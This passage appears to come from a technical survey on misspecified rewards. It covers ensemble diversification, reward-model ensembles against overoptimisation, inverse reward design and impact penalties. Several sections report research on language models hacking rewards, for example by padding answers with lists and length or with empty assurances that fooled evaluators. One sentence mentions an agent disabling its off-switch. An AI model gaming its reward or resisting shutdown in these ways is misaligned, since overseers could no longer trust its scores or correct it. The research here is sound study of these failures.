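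Some methods create the unfamiliar data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does not need a separate unlabelled set. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains on aerial and satellite images and blurs each one with probability 0.3. All heads learn the correct labels for clear images, while a separate loss term encourages them to differ on blurred ones. The aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) has the same aim, and treats an image as a likely outlier when its heads give inconsistent predictions. This kind of disagreement can warn an agent that its inputs are unfamiliar, but it does not necessarily reveal what people meant. For example, blurring a picture of a cow on grass does not separate the animal from the background, because both are still in the picture.

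The network's architecture and earlier training also matter, since they determine which features are easy to learn. Benoit and colleagues compared several pretrained networks on the photographs of birds and of household and office objects. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no network was best on both sets. They also could not identify a good network by its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy performed poorly in every case.

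The best architecture can even change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two misleading rules, one that a simple layered network tends to learn and one that ResNet18, an image-recognition network, tends to learn. They trained D-BAT with each network on the same labelled images. When the simple network's rule was always wrong on the unlabelled data, that network reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet18 reached 56.7%. When ResNet18's rule was always wrong instead, the simple network fell to 55.4% and ResNet18 rose to 77.0%. D-BAT's first model learns the misleading rule that its network tends to learn, and a second model trained to disagree with it learns the correct rule only if the misleading rule is wrong on the unlabelled data.

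In a two-dimensional task in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, 20 heads, each a straight-line classifier, together spanned the whole range of lines that fit the labels. Benoit and colleagues found no such benefit from adding models or heads with real images. When they went from two models to five, D-BAT's best accuracy on the birds stayed at 57.1% and DivDis's fell from 49.4% to 48.4%. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads.

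The cow and camel table suggests one reason. Once two heads have learned the animal and background rules, no other rule in the table is independent of both. The third head minimizes its mutual-information penalty by giving even odds for cows on sand and camels on grass, which adds no new reading. Real photographs have more features, but they also allow far more rules. A flexible network can fit the old images while giving any labels to n new ones, so with two labels there are 2ⁿ possible labelings.

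Diversity alone does not ensure that any candidate is good. For example, given one new photograph of a cow on sand and one of a camel on grass, the background rule gets both wrong, and the "cow or grass" and "cow and grass" rules get one right each. Any two of these three rules agree on at most one photograph, so the set is diverse, but none of them does better than guessing. Benoit and colleagues proved that the same can happen with 2n − 1 candidates on n new examples. The method therefore also needs networks whose inductive biases steer the search towards sensible rules.

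The strength of the penalty decides how far fit gives way to disagreement. Suppose D-BAT's unlabelled set contains all four kinds of photograph equally, h₁ is certain of the background rule, and old and new photographs of the same kind look alike. For a cow on grass, the labels favour "cow" and the penalty favours "camel". If p is the probability that h₂ gives to "cow", the relevant part of the loss is

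−½ log p − (α/4) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 2/(2 + α). With α = 0.2, h₂ is about 91% sure of the correct label. With α above 2, it calls the cow a camel. Tuning α can prevent this reversal, but Benoit and colleagues found that neither tuning α nor adding models could make up for unlabelled data with the wrong spurious ratio.

### Candidates that nobody would mean

The reversal also appears in a simplified task that Benoit and colleagues analysed mathematically. With a spurious ratio of ½, D-BAT's second model becomes the exact opposite of the misleading rule. This second model misclassifies every labelled example, so designers could reject it by checking its fit to those examples.

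They cannot reject every strange rule that way. Suppose all the new photographs come from a different camera that leaves a faint tint. A network could follow the background rule for untinted images and reverse it for tinted ones. This camera rule fits every label, disagrees with the background rule on every new photograph, and labels a tinted photograph of a camel on sand as a cow. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to produce diverse representations if telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature, and that a bad choice of unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut.

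Such a candidate lowers the score that a worst-case agent can guarantee. Suppose the score is the share of new photographs that the agent labels correctly, with equal numbers of all four kinds. If its candidates are the animal and background rules, it can give their shared answer where they agree and toss a coin elsewhere, which guarantees an expected score of ¾ under both. If its candidates are the background and camera rules, every answer is right under one and wrong under the other, so the best it can guarantee is ½, which it can achieve by tossing a coin for every photograph, including cows on grass. The agent is more cautious with the second pair because those rules disagree more, but its set still doesn't include the animal rule.

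*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent version of ACE for data in which a misleading feature matches the label in every example. It proposes learning a set of concepts instead of one, with candidates that need to disagree only on selected inputs. The animal and background rules can then agree about a cow on grass and still differ about a cow on sand. Selective disagreement alone does not exclude the camera rule, because that rule also fits the labels and differs from the animal rule on only half of the new photographs.

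## Errors that every ensemble member shares

Candidates can also agree and still be wrong. Most of the evidence comes from language models. Their developers often train a reward model, a network that scores responses to prompts. The training data are pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to write responses with high scores. In best-of-K search, they sample K responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates as well as responses that are good. Researchers call it overoptimisation or reward hacking when the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

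An ensemble of reward models is a candidate set whose members fit the same comparisons. Developers can combine the members' scores by taking the mean or the minimum, and they usually take the minimum separately for each response, which is stricter than the worst-case rule. In Grand-Clément's coin-flip example, each action has a minimum of 0, so taking the minimum action by action would make the coin flip worth 0 instead of ½.

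### What the minimum removes

Let q be the true quality of a response. Member j gives it the score

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where c is an error that all members make and u_j is member j's own error. The lowest score is then

min r_j = q + c + min u_j.

The shared error c cancels out of the difference between two members' scores, u_j − u_k. Taking the minimum therefore lowers a response's score when the members disagree about it, but leaves the shared error in place. This error does harm only if it varies between responses to the same prompt, for example because every member overrates long ones. If it is the same for every response, it doesn't change which one wins.

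Suppose an ensemble has five members whose individual errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The lowest of the five errors averages 1.16σ below zero, so the minimum reward estimate averages 1.16σ below the mean estimate. If σ is the same for all responses, taking the minimum lowers every response's score by the same amount on average and protects no better than taking the mean. Taking the minimum helps when members disagree more about bad responses than about good ones.

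Taking the minimum does harm when ensemble members disagree more about good responses than about bad ones. For example, a good response might have q = 2, no shared error and σ = 1, while a bad response has q = 0, a shared error of 3 and σ = 0.2. Their mean scores average 2 and 3, and their minimums average 0.84 and 2.77, so taking the minimum increases the bad response's lead from 1 to 1.93.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) states that taking the minimum works as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. Suppose five members have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chance that all five overrate a given response is then 1 in 32, or about 3%. Adding a shared overestimate of σ raises that chance to 42%, and a shared overestimate of 2σ raises it to 89%. When all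 five overrate a response, every weighted average of them does too, so the guarantee for averages of candidates doesn't help.

### Ensembles with different seeds

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, so that they could measure true quality by its scores. It labelled pairs of responses, and in one version of the experiment they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

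With best-of-K search up to K = 12,500, the ensembles achieved about 30% higher true quality than single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Neither the minimum nor a mean with a penalty for disagreement led to overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. In RLHF, the minimum and the penalised mean also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced quality.

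Taking the minimum can evidently work when most of the problem comes from errors that individual members don't share. The study made this likely by flipping labels at random, so the flips didn't favour any particular kind of response, whereas human labels can.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 reward models for every task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But in both summarisation and dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

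Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each reward model could add its own constant to all its scores for a given prompt. These constants don't affect which response scores highest under a single model or the mean, but they make the minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

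Varying the pretraining helped. For summarisation with the largest reward models, best-of-K search produced summaries that beat the original model's at these rates, according to a still larger reward model:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90% |

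The minimum did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on this task but worse overall.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent reward hacking. After RLHF, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred summaries only slightly longer than the rejected ones. A summariser trained for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the ensemble members agreed in rewarding these changes. They used the mean for this analysis, so it does not test the minimum directly, but taking the minimum cannot remove an error that all the members share.

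One explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses but underestimate it far from the training data. RLHF can move a language model into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. DivDis and D-BAT aim to make ensemble members extrapolate differently, whereas new random seeds do so only by chance.

A language model judge that had not seen the comparison data found more reward hacking than the large reward model did, which had been trained on that data. A judge trained on the same data as the ensemble may share its errors and so miss them.

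### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the cost of shared errors with an effective ensemble size. Let J be the number of members and ρ the correlation between two members' errors. If the shared and individual errors are independent, ρ is the shared error's portion of the total variance, Var(c)/(Var(c) + Var(u)). The effective size is

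J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

An ensemble's effective size is the number of members with independent errors whose mean would be equally accurate. For J members whose errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, it is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). With J = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the effective size is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Averaging the five scores reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 18%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent. Adding members barely helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 1.7 here.

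The formula applies only to the mean, but correlation also makes the minimum less conservative. If each member's total error has a standard deviation of 1, the minimum of five independent members is on average 1.16 below their mean. At ρ = 0.6, only 40% of the variance is specific to each member, and the gap shrinks to 0.74.

Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four reward models from three model families had an effective size of 1.56 on responses from one small language model and 1.49 on responses from another. They also cite Kohli's finding that nine leading judges from seven families had only about two effective votes.

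These measurements depend on what is used as the stand-in for true quality. For the panel of four, it was a fifth reward model's score, which was subtracted from each member's score. If the fifth model's errors are independent of the panel's, the subtraction adds the same error to every member and makes the effective size look too small. If the fifth model shares the panel's errors, those errors partly cancel, and the effective size can look too large.

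### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Developers might hope to find a shared error by studying the scores closely. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each response and averages zero across the responses to a prompt. Replace q with q + h and c with c − h. Every score stays the same, because

(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j.

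Suppose all five members of an ensemble score responses with lists 2 points higher than similar responses without them. The lists may make the responses 2 points better, or they may add nothing and every member overrates them. The scores are identical in both cases, and so are their mean, their minimum and the amount of disagreement, so no way of combining the scores can tell the cases apart. That requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

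Disagreement can even point the wrong way. When the shared and individual errors are independent,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response. Consider a panel of five with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1. Its disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of its mean's error is 1.02. In a second panel with no shared error and Var(u) = 1, disagreement is ten times as high, at 0.8, but the variance of the mean's error is only 0.2. A developer who trusted the more harmonious panel would choose the worse one.

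### What a longer search finds

Averages over all responses understate the danger, because search picks out the responses with the largest errors. Let v be the variance of the mean score's error, and suppose large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. Afrin and Shihab prove that after best-of-K search with the mean, the expected amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality is at most

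√(2v log K),

apart from any constant that applies to every response to the prompt. With v = 1, the bound is 2.6 for K = 32 and 4.3 for K = 12,500. Searching about 390 times as many responses thus raises it by 65%.

Larger ensembles reduce only the part of v that comes from errors the members don't share. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and ρ = 0.6, the bound for K = 32 is 2.63 with one member and 2.17 with five. With infinitely many members it would still be 2.04.

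A similar bound, twice as large, limits how much true quality the search loses. Let q be a response's true quality and z the error in its mean score. The chosen response has the highest score, so its q + z is at least as large as that of the truly best response. The quality lost is therefore at most the chosen response's error minus the best response's error. The loss may be much smaller in practice. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, and the average loss never exceeded 12% of its bound.

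Both bounds hold for the mean and for weighted averages with fixed weights. The bound on overrating also covers the minimum, because the minimum never exceeds the mean. The bound on lost quality does not extend to the minimum as simply, because one member's very low score for the best response can make the minimum reject it, even if the members' errors nearly cancel in the mean.

Neither bound gives much reassurance about RLHF, because both assume that the errors keep the same limited spread throughout the search. RLHF changes the language model that produces the responses, so as training proceeds, the model can increasingly write the kind of response that all the members overrate.

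Direct comparisons have found little difference between the mean and the minimum. In one test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Using the minimum selected a correct answer for 13 problems, and using the mean did so for 12. Only about 3% of the answers written by the language model were correct, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

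Fu and Xue (2026) caution in *UMM-RM* that ensembles can remain vulnerable when their members share similar biases. Their own method trains several specialised components and merges them into one reward model, and they compared it with ensembles of four seeds. In a test on people's choices between assistant responses, the ensemble mean picked the preferred response 55.0% of the time and the minimum 54.8%. A single reward model scored 44.6%, which is worse than guessing, and the best version of the merged model scored 57.6%.

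### Measuring quality from outside

An outside measure can reveal a shared error, but it has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two measures whose errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, they compare the ensemble's score with each measure and multiply the two discrepancies. On average, the measures' errors cancel, leaving the variance of the ensemble's error. This gives a bound on overrating and lost quality for any way of combining scores that is fixed in advance, including the minimum.

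Afrin and Shihab tried the method on 80 pairs of responses to mathematics problems, with the correct answers as one measure and a separate reward model as the other. The estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the bound ruled nothing out. They calculate that a useful bound would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

Good measures may also be hard to find. Two outside reward models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one must have been a poor guide to quality on the latter. This is a serious limitation because developers rely on reward models mainly for prompts that have no answer key.

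During training, however, a small amount of outside information can help a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, without showing it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". With the model acting as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that no other answer was possible.

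Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers. This made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average score kept rising, because the model had found phrases that raised most of the evaluators' scores.

The experiment averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, which gives great weight to a dissenting evaluator, as in Armstrong's logarithmic mix. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. A strict minimum would have given 0.01, so it might have offered protection for longer if one evaluator's probability stayed low. It could not have helped once the same phrases led all four evaluators to give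 "Yes" a high probability.

Showing the evaluator the correct answers to even a very small share of the training problems prevented most of the damage. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%. The answers appeared only in the evaluator's instructions, so the language model could not look up which problems had them. Correct answers are easy to provide for arithmetic because every problem has one short answer that someone can check.

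### What the proofs of benefit assume

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that ensembles can help when a language model maximises the average score of n reward models, with a penalty for departing from the original model. As n grows, the true reward approaches what training on the true reward would achieve, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

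The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, and that their average over that distribution equals the true reward for every response, which means c is zero everywhere. If c isn't zero, averaging more reward models brings the score closer to q + c. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this systematic bias to future work.

Training can greatly amplify a shared error. If the penalty has strength λ, training multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the score. If every reward model overscores a response by c, its odds against an accurately scored alternative are therefore too high by a factor of exp(c/λ). With c = 1 and λ = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, however many reward models are averaged.

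Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) take a worst case instead of a mean in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons of responses, without a separate reward model. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one model on each. It then puts the models on a common scale and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any model assigns it.

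Suppose one model assigns three responses the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If no correction is necessary, the minimums are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which rescale to ¼, ½ and ¼. The second response becomes the most likely, although it wasn't the most likely under either model, because both models gave it a reasonable probability.

Under the guarantee, the amount of data PEPO needs to compete with another policy depends on how well the comparisons cover that one policy's responses. For ordinary DPO, it depends on how well they cover the responses of every possible policy, so a few responses that the data barely cover can spoil the result.

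Barla and colleagues assume that one true reward function generates all the comparisons, with random errors that are more common when two responses are close in quality. If people systematically favour long responses, each subset of the comparisons contains the same bias, and the method treats it as part of the true reward. The proof also covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, which has no features that could lead all the models to extrapolate from short responses to long ones in the same wrong way.

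PEPO outperformed DPO in tests on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, so worst-case aggregation can be useful outside the conditions of the proof. However, each ensemble member in these tests was a small set of extra weights added to the same pretrained model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles with shared pretraining brought smaller gains than ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

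## Generating candidates from a list of features

Designers who don't want their candidates to depend on what neural networks happen to learn can write down the features that might matter and leave open only how much each one matters. The reward for a situation s is then a weighted sum,

R_θ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θ_kφ_k(s),

where φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in that situation and θᵢ is its weight. Each choice of weights θ is a candidate. For a robot crossing a field, the features might record whether a square is grass, dirt or the target. With weights of −0.2, 0.1 and 1, a path over two squares of grass and six of dirt to the target earns −0.4 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.2.

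A short list of features generates infinitely many candidate reward functions, and people can read the list. But every candidate gives the same reward to two situations with the same feature values.

### Treating a designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes a reward function with a particular training environment in mind. In its example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She doesn't anticipate that the robot might meet lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive into it. The paper proposes that the robot treat her reward only as evidence of which behaviour she wants in the training environment.

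Let θ̃ be the weights Alice wrote and θ* the weights she would have wanted. Let Φ̃ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows θ̃ in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(θ̃ | θ*) ∝ exp(β θ*·Φ̃),

where θ*·Φ̃ is the true reward of that robot's behaviour and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each weighting θ in light of what she wrote:

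P(θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ·Φ̃) / Z(θ).

Z(θ) sums the exponential term over every reward Alice could have written. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each reward, so the robot approximates it by using a sample of possible rewards or by summing over possible paths instead. Summing over paths treats Alice as if she had given about β demonstrations of good behaviour.

If the training environment has no lava, the lava count is zero whichever reward Alice writes, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula. If the prior P(θ) treats that weight as independent of the others, seeing her reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

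The robot then samples weightings from the posterior, gives them a common reference point, and chooses the path whose worst score across the samples is highest. Coverage now depends partly on chance. If one weighting in ten penalises lava heavily enough, 20 independent samples have a 12% chance of including no such weighting, and 50 samples have a 0.5% chance.

### The Lavaland tests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid world whose training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. About 5% of the test map is lava. They measured the share of runs in which a robot using their method entered lava, and compared it with the share for a robot that followed the written reward literally.

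In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. A robot that takes its given reward literally may cross the lava, while one that plans for the worst case avoids it because some of its sampled reward functions penalise lava.

Another version has two sensors that agree throughout training. In the test, lava registers as grass on the first sensor and as the target on the second. The training behaviour constrains only the combined weight on matching features from the two sensors. Suppose those combined weights are 1 for the target and −0.2 for grass. A candidate that relies only on the first sensor gives lava −0.2, and one that relies only on the second gives it 1. A real target earns 1 under both, so a robot that maximises its worst-case reward goes to the target.

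In the harder versions, each terrain produces its own distribution of 50-number observations, and there is no lava feature. In one of these versions, Alice fits a linear reward to 1,000 observations of dirt, grass and targets. The robot still avoided lava, and the results were similar to those for the versions with explicit terrain features, because linear rewards that implicitly penalise lava fit her training behaviour just as well as the reward she wrote does.

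In the other hard version, Alice trains a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and targets, then attaches rewards to its outputs. All the methods did worse in this version. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target, and this error misled the literal robot. The worst-case robot had to find linear rewards that reproduced behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, even though those labels are not a linear function of the observations. It also had to work out how uncertain those rewards were.

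Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be necessary.

### One minimum per path or one per step

The robot can take the minimum across the candidate rewards once for a whole path, which is the worst-case rule, or separately at every step. It avoided lava much more reliably when it took the minimum at every step.

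Suppose one sample assigns −10 to lava and +10 to swamp, and another reverses these values. A path across one square of each totals 0 under both samples, so a robot that scores each path by its minimum total chooses it over a safe detour worth −2. If the robot instead takes the minimum separately at each step, the path scores −20 and the robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the limited number of samples. To give full protection, the whole-path minimum needs a single sample that gives every terrain a low weight, while the step-by-step minimum only needs each terrain to have a low weight in at least one sample. Suppose we draw ten samples for five unfamiliar terrains, and each sample independently gives each terrain a low weight with probability ½. The chance that at least one sample gives all five terrains a low weight is about 27%,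 while the chance that each terrain has a low weight in at least one sample is over 99%.

Taking the minimum at each step is equivalent to taking the worst case over a larger candidate set, which contains every reward function that can use a different sample at each step. In the example, that set includes a reward function that assigns −10 to both lava and swamp, which is not a weighted average of the two samples. The gain in safety therefore comes from the extra candidates, which also make the robot more cautious.

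In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021), a simulated ground robot learns from demonstrations by computing the probability of every weighting on a grid, without sampling. It then measures the uncertainty of each weight by the entropy of its distribution. If the uncertainty passes a threshold, the robot gives that feature the lowest weight on the grid, and otherwise it uses the average. This produces a single reward that is pessimistic about every poorly known terrain at once. In two of three test scenarios, the robot avoided dangerous terrain completely. But the unfamiliar terrain was already on the list of features, as in the simplest version of Lavaland.

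### Features that no weighting can express

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They say that if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would approximate the true reward well.

The colours in their own illustrations show how badly this can go. Targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, pure yellow is full red plus full green, so under any linear reward without a constant term,

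reward of lava = reward of target − reward of grass.

If the target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, lava earns 1.2. Lava earns more than the target under every weighting that rewards the target and penalises grass, so sampling more of these weightings will not produce an exception.

More generally, suppose the training data determine the rewards of all familiar situations. If a new situation's features are a weighted sum of the features of familiar ones, every candidate gives it the same weighted sum of their rewards. Otherwise, candidates can differ on its reward without differing on any familiar one. This helps explain why the 50-number observations worked well. Ignoring random variation, three familiar terrains span at most three of the 50 dimensions, so lava very likely differs from them in some other dimension.

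The customer-service example has the same problem when its features are the click score and the smile score. Both equalled the reward throughout training, so the two weights must add up to 1. Every weighting that fits assigns the drug a reward of 7 and good service a reward of 6. The list allows infinitely many candidates, some with very large negative weights, but an agent using the worst-case rule still hands out the drug.

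If the designers add well-being as a third feature, the two plans tie when its weight is 1/15. A single candidate that gives it a higher weight is enough to make the rule prefer good service to the drug.

### Noticing that something is missing

A robot can sometimes tell that its list is incomplete because people's behaviour makes no sense under any weighting. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, assume that a person chooses path ξ with probability proportional to

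exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)),

where Φ(ξ) is the path's feature counts. A high β means that the person's choices closely follow the weights θ, and β = 0 means that they look random. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ, whose length they hold at 1 so that β values are comparable. If the most probable β is low for every θ, the robot should suspect that the person cares about something that isn't on its list.

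In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot's list of features contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weighting. Distance from the person's body was not on the list, and when people kept the cup away from their own bodies, confidence was low for all 19 weightings the robot considered.

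The robot failed to notice that a feature was missing from its list when that feature was correlated with a listed one. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that people were trying to avoid the laptop. The robot also sometimes treated a listed feature as missing. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the best path under the robot's feature lowered it immediately. Single demonstrations therefore looked poorly explained, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the feature clearly.

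The method also works when people push the robot to correct it. The robot looks for the smallest push u* that would have changed its listed features by the same amount as the actual push u, and estimates

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so it gives a high β. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup gives a low one, which suggests that the person wanted something else.

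Bobu and colleagues had another 12 participants correct either the cup's height or its tilt. The robot's feature list included the relevant feature in only half the tasks. When the feature was missing, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than treating every push as meaningful, but there was no significant difference when it was included. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour. The improvement came from ignoring pushes that the robot's features could not explain, so the robot still did not learn what people wanted.

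Low confidence in every weighting is evidence that the true extension is outside the set and that the worst-case rule's guarantee may not apply. This evidence gets weaker as the list of features gets longer, because some weighting is more likely to fit any given demonstration by chance. People also have to reveal the missing concern through their behavior, and they can't correct how a robot acts around lava while there is only grass around it.

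Once people know a feature is missing, they can teach it directly. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which a person provides a few short movements from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach a robot to avoid laptops, the person provides movements that start above a laptop and lead away from it. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each movement. Another approach edits the environment while keeping the robot's motion fixed, so that only the object that moved can explain the correction.

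### Letting language models write the list

Language models can propose features that a designer forgot. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which edits a robot's feature list after a spoken or written correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model adds distance from the laptop, broadens it to distance from all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. It also writes the code that computes the new features. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

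The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in grid worlds, including one with lava and a swamp. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst:

| Method | Feature missing | Irrelevant feature present | Both problems | Both, and a feature too narrow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only add features | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Start with a long list and delete | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
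| Ask for a whole new list at once | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

These results concern how well a robot learns one reward and may not apply to worst-case planning. Deleting a feature fixes its weight at zero in every candidate. That makes learning easier when the feature is irrelevant, but if the feature matters later, no candidate will penalize a path for doing badly on it. So a worst-case agent has reason to keep features that a language model would delete.

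FLEX relies on the model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. It also accounts only for concerns that someone has raised. If one language model writes the whole list, any feature it overlooks will be missing from every weighting, much as combining the members of an ensemble can't remove an error they all share.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to judge which listed features are likely to matter. The robot then looks for features that its demonstrations left unclear. Someone who shows it how to carry coffee might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The person may have paid no attention to the laptop, in which case every weight on it fits the demonstrations equally well, as every lava weight did in Lavaland. Or the person may not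 care about the laptop.

The robot identifies such features by checking whether they vary more across demonstrations than in simulations where it knows which features an agent is pursuing. It says that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations, rather than assuming the worst. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward better with these targeted requests than with random requests or just more data.

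The robot can only ask about features on its list. Merker and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a suitable list, and so does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how a robot should choose its questions about unclear features. Both allow a language model to produce the list from a task description, but neither tries to guarantee that the list is complete.

Designers can also learn the features from people's judgements. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) models each person's preferences between a language model's responses as a weighted sum of features learned from many people. The system can then adapt to someone new by estimating their weights, even if nobody in the training data shared their preferences. Its accuracy depends on both the number of people who gave feedback and the number of examples, so features learned from many judgements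 by a few people may not include what others care about.

### Protecting the ability to pursue other rewards

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, say that designers may be unable to specify a reasonable set of reward functions for a worst-case method. They propose attainable utility preservation, which doesn't need a list of what people might want. The agent pursues its main reward while minimizing changes in how well it could pursue other, randomly generated rewards.

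Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could expect to earn under random reward i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the main reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pushing a crate into a corner, for example, makes every arrangement with the crate elsewhere unreachable. Some of the random rewards will value those arrangements, so the agent incurs a penalty even if none of the rewards is about crates. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost any reward.

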